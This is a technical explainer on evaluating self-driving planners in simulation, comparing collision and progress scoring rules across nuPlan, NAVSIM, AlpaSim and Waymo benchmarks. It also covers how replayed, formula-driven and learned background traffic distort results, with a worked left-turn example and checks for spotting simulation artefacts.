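The collision rule counts only at-fault collisions, which excludes those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still and those in which someone hits it from behind. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the scenario's score to zero, and one with an object such as a traffic cone halves it. *NAVSIM* uses the same rule. Implementing it requires definitions of "standing still" and "behind". Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, documentation for an open-source driving system, treats a vehicle as stopped below 0.05 m/s and another as behind it at angles beyond 150 degrees.

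In the running example, the waiting planner isn't at fault. A planner that turned at 6 m/s would be, because the oncoming car would hit its side in the middle of the junction. But under the rule, a planner that stopped halfway across the oncoming lane just before the oncoming car arrived would not be at fault, because it was standing still, even though this is one of the worst things a car could do in that situation.

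The rule can also count an at-fault collision when the planner did nothing wrong. Dauner and colleagues point out that the tracks include only road users that the recording car could detect at the time. Suppose the recording car waited behind a van that hid a parked car further on. If the planner pulls out past the van early, the parked car is missing from the simulation until the moment the recording car first detected it. It then appears directly in front of the ego vehicle, causing a collision that no planner could have avoided.

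Cornelisse and colleagues use a shorter rule, adapted from *NAVSIM*. A collision is at-fault if the other road user is in front of the ego vehicle at impact and the ego vehicle is moving towards it. This leaves out collisions in which another vehicle hits the side of the ego vehicle in an intersection. If the ego vehicle turns left at 6 m/s, its centre has already passed the crossing point when the oncoming car hits it. The oncoming car is then beside it and slightly behind, so the planner isn't at fault under this rule. Interactive scenarios should expose failures to give way on a left turn, but this rule can miss them.

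It helps to score the recorded driver before any planner. In Waymax, the recorded drivers were scored as colliding in 0.6% to 0.7% of runs and as leaving the road in 0.3% to 0.4%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to noise in the data. On nuPlan's Val14 scenarios, the recorded drivers scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 98 for staying on the road. A planner that scores 99 on collisions there has matched the human driver, and the last point may be unobtainable.

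### Progress and combined scores

A planner that never moves will rarely cause a collision, so every benchmark also measures progress. Waymax divides the distance the ego vehicle covers along the route by the distance the recorded driver covered. In the running example, a driver who turned at a steady 8 m/s covered 64 m in 8 s. Suppose the waiting planner stops after 16 m, lets the oncoming car pass at 4.4 s, and then accelerates at 2 m/s². It covers another 13 m before the run ends, so its progress is 29 / 64, or 45%. The ratio can also exceed 100%, which isn't always a sign of good driving. Some planners that Fu and colleagues trained by trial and error averaged between 178% and 215%, so they drove about twice as far as the human in the same time.

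nuPlan combines its scores as follows:

score = N × A × D × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

The four factors in front can reduce the whole score to zero:

- N is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, ½ after one with an object, and otherwise 1.
- A is 0 if the car left the drivable area.
- D is ½ if the car drove more than 2 m against the traffic, and 0 if it drove more than 6 m.
- M is 0 if the car made less than 20% of the human's progress.

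The rest is a weighted average of four terms. T is 1 if time to collision stayed above 0.95 s, P is progress capped at 1, S is compliance with the speed limit, and C is comfort, judged by limits on acceleration and jerk.

The waiting planner's score is (5 + 5 × 0.45 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.83, if it gets full marks for everything except progress. The hit from behind does not lower this score. Cornelisse and colleagues use a much stricter score, which is 1 if the vehicle reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Their goal is the recording car's last recorded position. The waiting planner would be about 35 m from it when time ran out, so it would score 0. The collision with the third car would also make the score 0, because any collision does, whether or not the planner is at fault.

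Neither score distinguishes a scrape from a severe crash. For that, Cornelisse and colleagues compute the change in the ego vehicle's speed at impact:

Δv = 1.1 × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the ego vehicle and m₂ the mass of the other road user, both estimated from their size or type. The closing speed is how fast the two are approaching along the line between their centres. The 1.1 allows for a slight bounce. (The formula as printed in the paper has the sign of the closing speed reversed. Anyone who copies it literally will discard the real impacts and keep cases where the two are moving apart.)

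If the third car hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 6.3 m/s and the two cars weigh the same, Δv is 3.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, Δv is only 0.5 m/s, because a person barely slows a 1,500 kg car. Δv describes the danger to the people inside the ego vehicle, so testers should score collisions with pedestrians and cyclists separately, for example by impact speed.

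### NAVSIM and AlpaSim

A planner that works from camera images is difficult to test in closed loop on recorded data, because once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, there are no images from its new position. The two best-known benchmarks for such planners handle this problem differently.

*NAVSIM* avoids the problem by simulating only one four-second path, which the planner chooses based on real images. The simulator drives that path with nuPlan's controller and a bicycle model in 0.1-second steps. Unlike in a closed-loop test, the planner can't correct its mistakes, and these don't affect later decisions.

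In the running example, the four-second run is too short to show whether the waiting planner would set off again after stopping, because it ends just as the oncoming car reaches the crossing point.

To check whether the short test predicts closed-loop results, *NAVSIM* ran 151 planners through both, using nuPlan's simulator on 396 scenarios. For every type of planner, the *NAVSIM* score matched the closed-loop score better than a score based on distance from the human path did. Some of that agreement arises because *NAVSIM*'s score is a reworked version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The paper also warns that a planner with a high *NAVSIM* score doesn't always drive well in closed loop.

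The first version of the score multiplied the penalties for collisions and road departure by a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. It left out red lights because the recorded drivers often appeared to run them, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, attribute to nuPlan's traffic-light labels being partly filled in afterwards. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the second version multiplies in penalties for driving against the traffic and for running red lights, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. It also gives a planner full marks on any item that the human driver failed, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). This removes the effect of many labelling errors, but it also means the planner loses no marks on items where the human really did drive badly.

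The second version also partly tests recovery. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes how the organisers render camera views in advance from other positions, headings and speeds near the recorded ones. The planner plans again from these views, and the views closest to where its first path ended count most.

The AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA, KE:SAI and a group at the University of Hong Kong ran in 2026, tests planners in a fully closed loop. The simulator rebuilds the recorded street in 3D and renders new camera images from wherever the planner has driven. A planner can therefore fail by misreading an image, which the simulators in the table don't test when they run on tracks alone. KE:SAI says that planners must also fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and should aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second, as they would need to in a car.

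Scenes on the challenge's nuPlan track last five seconds. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026), which describes the track's winning entry, gives the scoring rule. A scene scores zero if the planner has an at-fault collision, leaves the road, or strays more than 4 m to either side of the human's path. Otherwise, the score is the planner's progress as a fraction of the human's, divided by 0.8 and capped at 1. By this formula, the waiting planner, with 45% of the human's progress, would score 0.57.

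The 4 m limit brings back some of the weakness of open-loop tests. Lanes are often about 3.5 m wide, so a planner that changes lanes where the human didn't has little room left before it fails. Shu and colleagues say such failures were rare.

They entered several variants of one planner, which give a good illustration of how much the choice of score matters:

| | Capability score | Mean scene score | Distance per at-fault incident |
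|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified planner | 2444 | 0.921 | 0.83 km |
| Light version | 2573 | 0.969 | 1.77 km |
| Version with lead-vehicle rules | 2552 | 0.975 | 3.55 km |
| Full version | 2535 | 0.976 | 2.28 km |

A different version ranks first in each column. The light version won because the organisers rank entries by the capability score, which they fit to the results of all entries together. The 95% interval for its score is about 300 points wide and includes the scores of all the other versions in the table, so the ranking among these versions means little. All three modified versions did have fewer incidents per kilometre than the original.

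Safety and progress can also conflict. On a separate set of 3,625 scenes, Shu and colleagues added basic safeguards, such as keeping a stopped car stopped until the vehicle ahead moves off. Scenes with an at-fault collision or a road departure fell from 103 to 90, but the mean score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.924, because the car lagged behind the human driver. With the full version, 45 such scenes remained, of which 38 were road departures and seven were collisions. The score on this track therefore depends more on keeping clear of the road edge than on dealing with other road users.

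Scoring code is also easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists faults that the organisers found during the competition. At first, the nuPlan track didn't check for road departures. In some scenes, the recorded human path counted as a violation. On 22 October the organisers fixed a fault that had wrongly failed planners for leaving the 4 m corridor, and rescored the existing entries.

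### Random scenarios against interactive ones

The study by Cornelisse and colleagues is one of the few that score the same planners on both random and selected scenarios. They wanted to find out how little human driving a planner needs to learn from. They trained a small network by self-play, in which it drove every vehicle in the simulation and learned by trial and error. It gained a point for reaching its goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road.

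Planners trained only by self-play may learn to drive in ways that work among copies of themselves but not among people. To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the cars that recorded the traffic, using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving. They then penalised the self-play planner for choosing actions to which this network assigned a low probability.

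They compared the result with two alternatives. One was the same self-play without the penalty, and so without any human driving. The other was SMART, a model that learned by imitation from all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenarios, or about 52 days of driving, and then had further training in simulation. All the planners drove the 10,000 random scenarios, and then the 200 with the most path crossings. The results with replayed traffic were:

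| | At-fault, random | At-fault, interactive | Score, random | Score, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.973 | 0.935 |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.976 | 0.949 |
| Self-play with no human driving | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.654 | 0.433 |

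Cornelisse and colleagues write that on the interactive scenarios their planners still beat both alternatives "by the same margins". Their at-fault collision rates don't support this for SMART. SMART's rate was at least twice that of their planners on the random scenarios, but within their planners' range on the interactive ones. The interactive rates have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the test can't show a difference between SMART and their planners. SMART is also within the range when every collision is counted, at 5.4% compared with 4.2% to 6.0% for their planners, so their shorter at-fault rule doesn't explain why the gap closed.

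The gap in the overall score grew from about 0.3 to about 0.5, mostly because SMART often didn't reach its goal in time. On the random scenarios, it collided in 4.4% of runs and left the road in 1.1%, but 35% of its runs scored zero. So in at least 29% of runs, it stayed on the road without colliding but didn't arrive in time.

SMART's lower score may not mean that it drives badly. The self-play planners are told the recording car's final position and learn to drive there. SMART is a traffic model, which normally continues the motion it sees without being given a destination. If the human turned left and SMART safely went straight, SMART would score zero. The interactive set probably has more turns than the random one, so this would happen more often there. Some of the difference in score therefore comes from the self-play planners being given the destination. A fairer comparison would give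 SMART the route, or score it only on runs where it chose the same direction as the human.

The comparison with plain self-play is more reliable, because the two planners have the same goals and the same training apart from the penalty. On the interactive scenarios, plain self-play had an at-fault collision in 4.9% of runs, about twice the rate of the planners that learned from human driving. Its collisions on the random scenarios were also more severe than those of the planner with the penalty. In 23.3% of them, the ego vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 mph (6.7 m/s), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 2.0%, or a single collision, for the planner with the penalty. The worst collision changed the ego vehicle's speed by 14.8 m/s without the penalty and 7.4 m/s with it.

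The random scenarios probably understate the difference between these two planners. Each run ends when the vehicle reaches its goal, and the plain self-play planner drove much faster, finishing in 3.8 s on average against 6.4 s with the penalty. It spent about 40% less time in traffic but still collided three times as often per run. Its at-fault collision rate per second of driving was about five times as high.

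Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the interactive scenarios with IDM traffic. The three planners with human driving data had at-fault collision rates of 2.2% to 3.6%, no better than with replay. They also trained planners against replayed traffic instead of against copies of the same planner. Those planners had an at-fault collision in only 0.2% to 0.3% of runs with replayed traffic, well below any figure in the table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of runs when every vehicle ran the same planner. A very low collision rate in replayed traffic can therefore result from training on traffic that never reacts.

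## What goes wrong when the planner leaves the recorded path

Replayed traffic distorts the results of any planner that drives differently from the person in the recording. In the running example, the planner braked at 2 m/s² to let the oncoming car go first, and the replayed third car ran into the ego vehicle. If the planner brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap behind the ego vehicle after t seconds is 10 − 1.5t² metres, so the third car hits it after 2.6 s, at a closing speed of about 7.7 m/s. By then the ego vehicle has almost stopped, 9 m short of the crossing point.

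A real driver would have braked. Even after taking a full second to react, the driver would have needed to brake at only 2.5 m/s², less hard than the ego vehicle did. The collision is an artefact of the simulation and would not have happened on the road.

A replayed car can hit the ego vehicle from behind even if the ego vehicle doesn't brake hard. If both cars follow the same path, the collision happens once the ego vehicle has fallen behind its own recorded position by the gap between the two cars in the log. With a 10 m gap, the replayed car hits the ego vehicle after 10 s if the planner drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded driver.

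Replay can also make a scenario too easy. Suppose the oncoming driver in the log slowed from 12 to 9 m/s to make room for the turning car. The replayed car slows at the same moment whatever the planner does, so a planner that pulls out carelessly still gets the extra room. Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a planner trained on replay can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees instead of negotiating for one.

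### How often replayed cars cause the crash

*AETHER* offers the clearest measurement. It rebuilds nuScenes recordings in 3D so that planners that work from sensor data can drive through them. It tests four such planners (UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion) on 55 scenes. Each planner drove each scene for up to 12 s from three starting states: the recorded one, and two with small random changes in position, heading and speed. The planners drove from each state once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, which gave 656 usable pairs of runs.

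In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path at its recorded speed and brakes when the ego vehicle or another car blocks its way. Once the way is clear, it speeds up to rejoin its recorded timeline.

With replay, between 39% and 47% of each planner's runs ended in a collision. In 195 runs, the planner had a collision that wasn't its fault under the scoring rule, and 98% of these collisions were rear-end. Only 6% happened within two seconds after the ego vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s², so most happened because the planner was gradually falling behind the recording. With reactive traffic, the number of runs with a collision that wasn't the planner's fault fell to 9.

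The number of runs with an at-fault collision rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic. The paper's abstract says that replay under-counts the collisions that the planner causes, but the evidence is weak. The rise is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10, so there may have been no change. All four planners had slightly more at-fault collisions with reactive traffic, but they drove the same 55 scenes, so their results aren't independent. The reactive version can also add cars when fewer than five are moving near the ego vehicle, and denser traffic could explain a small rise.

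Replay greatly inflated the number of collisions here, but the planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic. The differences between neighbours in the ranking were too small to be reliable.

How serious the problem is depends on how far a planner strays. The planners in *AETHER* worked from reconstructed camera images and often drove well away from the recorded path. Collisions of every kind were far rarer in the replay tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, where planners received clean tracks.

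### Cars that follow a formula

The usual way to make background traffic react is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 to model congestion. It computes a car's acceleration as

a = a_max × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / g)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(a_max × b))

v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, g its gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv how much faster it is than that vehicle. The desired gap s*, in the second line, is the sum of a minimum gap s₀, a distance that grows with speed (T is a time headway), and an extra distance when the car is closing in. The constants a_max and b are the car's maximum acceleration and a comfortable deceleration. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap is smaller than s*, it brakes.

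*AETHER* uses s₀ = 2.5 m, T = 1.2 s, a_max = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². With these settings, and with v₀ starting at its recorded 8 m/s, the artefact disappears because the third car in the running example stops behind the braking ego vehicle and never brakes harder than 3 m/s².

However, the third car also brakes before it needs to. At 8 m/s the desired gap is 2.5 + 8 × 1.2 = 12.1 m, but the recorded driver was only 10 m back. The formula therefore gives a deceleration of 2.9 m/s² at the first step, before the ego vehicle has done anything unusual. Many real drivers follow more closely than the formula allows. *AETHER* handles this by making recorded cars ignore one another while both are within a metre of their recorded timelines, but this exception doesn't cover the ego vehicle.

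A bigger weakness is that the formula makes a car respond only to a vehicle ahead on its own path. Suppose the planner turns left at 6 m/s, too slowly to get out of the oncoming car's way. In *AETHER*, a vehicle counts as being on another car's path once its centre is within half their combined widths plus 0.4 m of that path. If both cars are 2 m wide, the ego vehicle meets this condition after about 3.3 s. The oncoming car is then some 8 m from the crossing point and still travelling at 12 m/s. Stopping in that distance takes nearly 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake. The formula gives a deceleration of over 100 m/s², so the outcome depends on the simulator's braking limit. A human driver would probably have seen the car begin to turn and slowed much earlier.

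nuPlan's version of IDM keeps cars in the centre of their lane. In a junction example from Peng and colleagues, a car cuts across the ego vehicle's path because it follows its lane's centre line exactly, where a human would have steered slightly wide. Elsewhere in the scene, a car always takes the right of way because it doesn't react to the ego vehicle at all. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also notes that IDM reactions can be unnatural.

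These faults affect some planners more than others. *CaRL* (2025) tested several planners on nuPlan's Val14 scenarios with replayed and IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, scored 90 with replay and 83 with IDM traffic. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, scored above 92 with both. Imitation planners learn from recordings of human drivers, so IDM cars are unfamiliar to them. PDM-Closed uses the IDM formula to control its own speed.

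### Learned traffic

The alternative is a model that has learned from recordings how road users move. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until plausible paths for several cars remain. The simulator updates these paths ten times a second as the ego vehicle moves.

Peng and colleagues give each car an interaction score based on its distance from the ego vehicle, its relative speed and the difference in heading. The cars with the highest scores use the model to react, and the rest replay their recorded tracks. This saves computing time and limits how far the simulated traffic can drift from the training data.

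Realism was measured by time to collision, and the learned traffic matched the recordings much better than IDM traffic, which kept unusually large margins. IDM cars never left the road, but they collided with the ego vehicle more often than the learned cars did (2.3% against 1.5%).

The planners' scores changed a lot. The table shows results on Test14-hard, which Cheng and colleagues built from PDM-Closed's worst scenarios. The replay scores come from their work, and the others from *nuPlan-R*.

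| | Replay | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 72.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 15 points with IDM traffic but loses by 6 with learned traffic. Diffusion Planner also overtakes PDM-Closed with learned traffic, as its score rises from 68.8 to 75.7. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplified traffic and that their own benchmark is fairer.

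The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In the bottom row, the same human driving scores 17 points lower when IDM cars replace the replayed ones, so IDM traffic clearly creates problems that weren't in the recorded drive. However, the scores with learned traffic are all within about 2 points of those with replay, and the same is true of these three on Test14-random. The learned traffic may have reproduced what real drivers would have done, or it may have stayed close to the log, since many cars were still replaying it, and so shared some of replay's faults. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

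The reversal also has limits. The way Test14-hard was selected biases it against PDM-Closed, and on Test14-random with learned traffic, PDM-Closed still beat PlanTF by 91 to 85. Even on the hard set, PDM-Closed scored above zero slightly more often than PlanTF, in 80.9% of scenarios against 79.4%.

### Waymo's realism score

Most developers of learned traffic models compare them on Waymo's Sim Agents leaderboard. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model gets one second of history and a map, and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene, including the recording car. The leaderboard scores how well these versions fit what happened.

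Since each scene has only one recorded future, the score can't compare two sets of futures directly. Instead, it works as follows:

1. For each road user at each time step, compute a set of features from the 32 simulated futures. They cover motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest road user, time to collision) and the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge, running a red light).
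2. For each feature, turn the 32 values into an estimated probability distribution.
3. Look up how much probability that distribution gives to the recorded value.
4. Combine the results for all the features in a weighted average.

Suppose the oncoming car in the running example was travelling at 12 m/s two seconds into the recording. The speed feature scores well if 24 of the 32 simulated versions have the car close to that speed, because the recorded value is then likely under the model, and badly if only two do. The real calculation also smooths the distribution. Features are weighted unequally, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more because they are safety failures. Even a perfect traffic model would score below 1, because people act differently in the same situation and the model can't put all its probability on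 the recorded behavior.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores under the current rules, which date from 2025. A model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity scores 0.399, the diffusion model VBD scores 0.720, and SMART-R1 scores 0.786. SMART-R1's developers started with SMART, which generates motion one short step at a time, much as a language model generates words, and refined it by trial and error.

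A model with a high realism score doesn't necessarily drive safely. Cornelisse and colleagues scored the planners described in the previous section as if they were traffic models. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often on random scenarios than the self-play planners that had learned from a little human driving, which scored 0.725. Plain self-play scored 0.68, and its speeds, accelerations and distances to other road users were the least like those in the recordings.

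Developers have also begun to train on the realism score itself. *RLFTSim* (2026) refines a model already trained on recordings, using the score as the reward. This should raise the score, but it makes the score weaker evidence of realism in general, because the model may improve only on the features the score measures.

For planner testing, the main limitation of Waymo's simulation challenge is that each entrant's software controls both the car that made the recording and the other road users. Waymo requires entrants to keep the car's driving model separate from the traffic model, so that the traffic model could in principle work with a different planner. But the same developer supplies both models, and both aim to reproduce the same recordings, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how the traffic responds to a planner that departs from them. The simulation also leaves out road users who enter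 the scene after the first step.

### Traffic that has to react

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built a test for exactly that. They needed scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the log in a reasonable way and somebody else has to respond. Drawing such paths by hand would have taken too long, so they generated them:

1. They picked nuPlan scenes where other vehicles were close enough to interact with the ego vehicle.
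2. They ran Diffusion Planner 16 times on each scene, without route instructions and with extra randomness, to get a variety of paths.
3. They removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, broke the limits of vehicle motion, involved little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles.
4. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

The final set has 2,636 scenarios. In 937, the ego vehicle follows roughly its recorded path but at a different speed. In 900, it takes a shifted position, such as another lane, and in 799 it goes in a different direction. When the other vehicles replay their recorded tracks, 83% of the scenarios contain at least one collision with the ego vehicle. The 83% isn't an estimate of how often replay fails in general, because Zhang and colleagues selected the scenarios to make replay fail.

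They then let six learned models control the traffic while the ego vehicle drove its fixed path, and counted the vehicles that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. They also ran the models the way Waymo's challenge does, with the model driving the ego vehicle too. The table gives the average number of at-fault vehicles per scenario. Position error is how far the simulated paths were from the recorded ones when the model also drove the ego vehicle.

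| | Ego vehicle departs from the log | Model also drives the ego vehicle | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.983 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.80 m |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.83 m |

Every model did better than replay, but for the three best, the count was 11 to 15 times higher when the ego vehicle departed from the log than when the model controlled all road users. SMART and TrajTok had won Waymo's challenge in 2024 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to fit recordings and so handle unfamiliar behaviour badly. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the log. When CTG controls the car behind, that car carries on almost as recorded and hits the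 ego vehicle. Under CATK, the car slows too little and also hits it, while under TrajTok it slows in time.

Realistic models didn't always react well. MTR's paths were further from the recorded ones than CTG's, and 14% of its vehicles' movements needed sharper steering than the test allows, but its cars hit the ego vehicle less than a quarter as often. Zhang and colleagues also point out that CATK is more realistic than SMART but reacts slightly worse, though the difference (0.1426 versus 0.1419) is negligible. The three most realistic models were also the three that reacted best, so a realism score is still useful for ruling out poor models, but not for predicting which of the good ones will react well.

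The counts probably overstate the problem for a real test, because the ego vehicle in this benchmark never reacts either. A planner under test would often brake or steer away from a car that failed to give way.

The models also reacted better when they planned more often. A model that plans two seconds ahead and carries out the whole plan can't respond to anything the ego vehicle does during those two seconds. Planning more than once a second generally helped, though some models lost accuracy when they planned very often because small errors built up.

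### Mixing replayed and reactive traffic

*AETHER* and *nuPlan-R* both combine the two kinds of traffic. In *AETHER*, every recorded vehicle can react, but only when something blocks it. In *nuPlan-R*, a few vehicles react all the time and the rest never do. *AETHER* preserves more of the recording, but *nuPlan-R* produces richer reactions, such as steering around another car, which vehicles in *AETHER* can't do because they never leave their recorded paths.

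Mixing reactive and replayed cars can also cause collisions. In *nuPlan-R*, if a reactive car slows for the ego vehicle and the car behind it is replayed, the replayed car will run into it, as the third car did in the running example. The collision doesn't involve the ego vehicle, but the planner then faces a scene in which two cars overlap.

Yadav and Meisen trained a model on nuScenes to predict and drive the ego vehicle's path, using replayed traffic, reactive traffic, or about half of each. When the model replanned once a second, it collided in 2.24% of runs after training with replay, 2.10% with reactive traffic and 2.00% with the mixture. These differences are similar in size to the variation between training runs, which was about 0.15 points. Reactive training gave over 23% fewer collisions in the first second, but training with replay did better in the last two seconds. They suggest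 that cars driven by a learned model become passive over longer runs, while replayed cars keep driving assertively.

Yadav and Meisen used only replayed traffic for the test itself. They argue that with reactive traffic, the result would have reflected both the planner's skill and the accuracy of the traffic model. This argument is reasonable for short runs like theirs, which lasted six seconds. In longer runs, or with planners that stray further from the recorded path, the replayed cars introduce errors too.

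### Planners that read camera images

For planners that work from camera images, the simulator also has to render the view from each new position. The usual method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many small, soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real photographs.

Nothing forces the blobs to look right from positions off the recorded path. Half a metre to one side, the image is usually still good, but three metres away it may include surfaces that no camera saw, which causes blur, holes and specks floating in the air. *AETHER* uses a second model to repair such images. VAD completed 42% of its route on average with that model and 10% without it.

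Even with repair, a tester needs to know when the images are too poor to blame the planner for a crash. *AETHER* sets a limit based on the planner's own ability to detect objects. It places the ego vehicle at different distances to the side of the recorded path, measures how well the planner detects cars and pedestrians at each distance, and finds the furthest distance at which detection stays at 90% or more of its level on the path. This was 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. The simulator flags a time step as trusted if the ego vehicle is within that distance and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one.

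Across all runs, 78% of steps were trusted, and most of the others failed because of heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. For VAD the share was 51%, so faulty images may have contributed to about half of its at-fault collisions.

The flag has several limits. It compares detection off the path with detection on the path, where the images are already worse than real ones. UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real photographs and 0.265 on images rendered from the same positions. The other two planners gave no readable detections, so the flag used UniAD's distance limit for them. The result also depends on the heading limit, since tightening it to 5 degrees reduced VAD's share of trusted at-fault collisions from 51% to 35%. Good detection may also not be enough to trust a result. When UniAD started 3 m to the side of the recorded path, its driving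 score was half its score on the path, although its detection had barely changed. UniAD may be bad at recovering, or the images may have caused errors in another part of the system.

*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao et al., 2026) tested how much the images of other vehicles matter. A rebuilt scene shows a vehicle only as well as the recording car captured it. If the recording car followed a van for ten seconds, the simulator has a good image of the van's rear and almost nothing of its front. When a tester turns the van round to approach the ego vehicle, the planner must react to a shape with missing or distorted sides.

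One experiment used nine Waymo scenes with all moving road users removed except one vehicle, which was made to cut in, approach head-on or stand facing the ego vehicle. With two settings for distance and speed, this gave 54 test cases. The same planner drove each case twice with identically set up positions and bounding boxes, once with the other vehicle as rebuilt from the recording and once with a complete 3D version that a generative model had produced from a single photograph of it.

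The planner finished 12 of the 54 runs without a collision when it saw the rebuilt vehicles and 34 when it saw the complete ones, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% interval, 26 to 56). Two other ways of generating complete vehicles gave 33 and 30 collision-free runs, so the improvement came from showing the planner whole vehicles and depended little on how they were generated.

The planner would have been at fault in many of these collisions under any scoring rule, and a tester who saw only the scores would have called it dangerous. But the experiment doesn't show that 34 is the right number, because it had no real runs to compare with, and a clean generated vehicle may be easier to recognise than a real one in rain or low sun.

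### Choosing a traffic model

Which traffic model suits a test depends mostly on how far the planner is likely to stray from the recorded path and what the scenarios involve.

| Traffic | Prefer it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | runs are short, the planner stays near the recorded path, or results must repeat exactly | hits from behind, and cars that give way to nobody |
| Replay, with IDM braking when blocked | the planner may be slower than the recorded driver | late reactions to vehicles that cross or merge |
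| IDM throughout | the test is mainly about following other cars | cars that ignore anyone outside their lane, and an advantage for rule-based planners |
| Learned | the test is about junctions, merges and lane changes | cars that stick too closely to the log, and collisions that the model causes |

For stress tests drawn from recordings, replay with braking when blocked is a sensible default. It keeps the interaction the scenario was selected for and removes most of the artefacts that *AETHER* found. For scenarios like the running example, where the oncoming driver's response matters, a learned model is better if it has done well in a test like *ReactSim-Bench*. Testers who want traffic that deliberately causes danger need the methods in the next section.

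When two planners perform similarly, it helps to test them with more than one kind of traffic. A ranking that holds in every kind is much more convincing than one that depends on which kind is used, as the ranking of PDM-Closed and PlanTF does.

### Spotting artefacts

The following checks catch most of the problems described above:

- **Score the recorded human path with each kind of traffic.** If its score drops sharply when only the traffic changes, as it did from 86 to 69 with IDM traffic, some of the planners' losses probably come from the traffic too. The recorded path can't adapt to cars that behave differently, so a small drop is normal.
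- **Look at how far the ego vehicle has fallen behind.** For each hit from behind, compare the ego vehicle's distance behind its recorded position with the gap in the log. If they are about equal, a replayed car drove into a planner that was merely slower.
- **Repeat each collision with the other kind of traffic.** Start from the same state and change nothing else. A collision that happens with both replayed and reactive traffic is more likely to be the planner's doing. The repeat needs more than one run if the planner or the traffic has any randomness. In *AETHER*, the outcome changed in 5% to 6% of runs even when nothing in the setup had changed.
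- **Watch for cars that react to nothing.** A car that brakes on an empty road is probably giving way to the recorded ego vehicle. Any planner that benefits from the gap has had an easier test than the log suggests.
- **Check what changed along with the traffic.** When *AETHER* replaced its traffic with three IDM cars, the collision outcome changed in about half of the runs and UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The new traffic was also much sparser, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the formula.
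- **For camera-based planners, record the distance and heading from the recorded path at each collision.** Look at the images the planner received just before it, and repeat the run with a complete model of the vehicle it hit.

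## Editing recorded scenarios to make them dangerous

Recorded traffic contains only the dangerous situations that occurred while the sensors were running, and very few of those are collisions. The planner under test also wasn't driving when the logs were recorded, so if it tends to pull out slightly too late, the logs may contain no situation that exposes this. Testers therefore edit recorded scenarios. They keep the map and most of the traffic, and change one road user's motion or add a new road user until there is a risk of collision.

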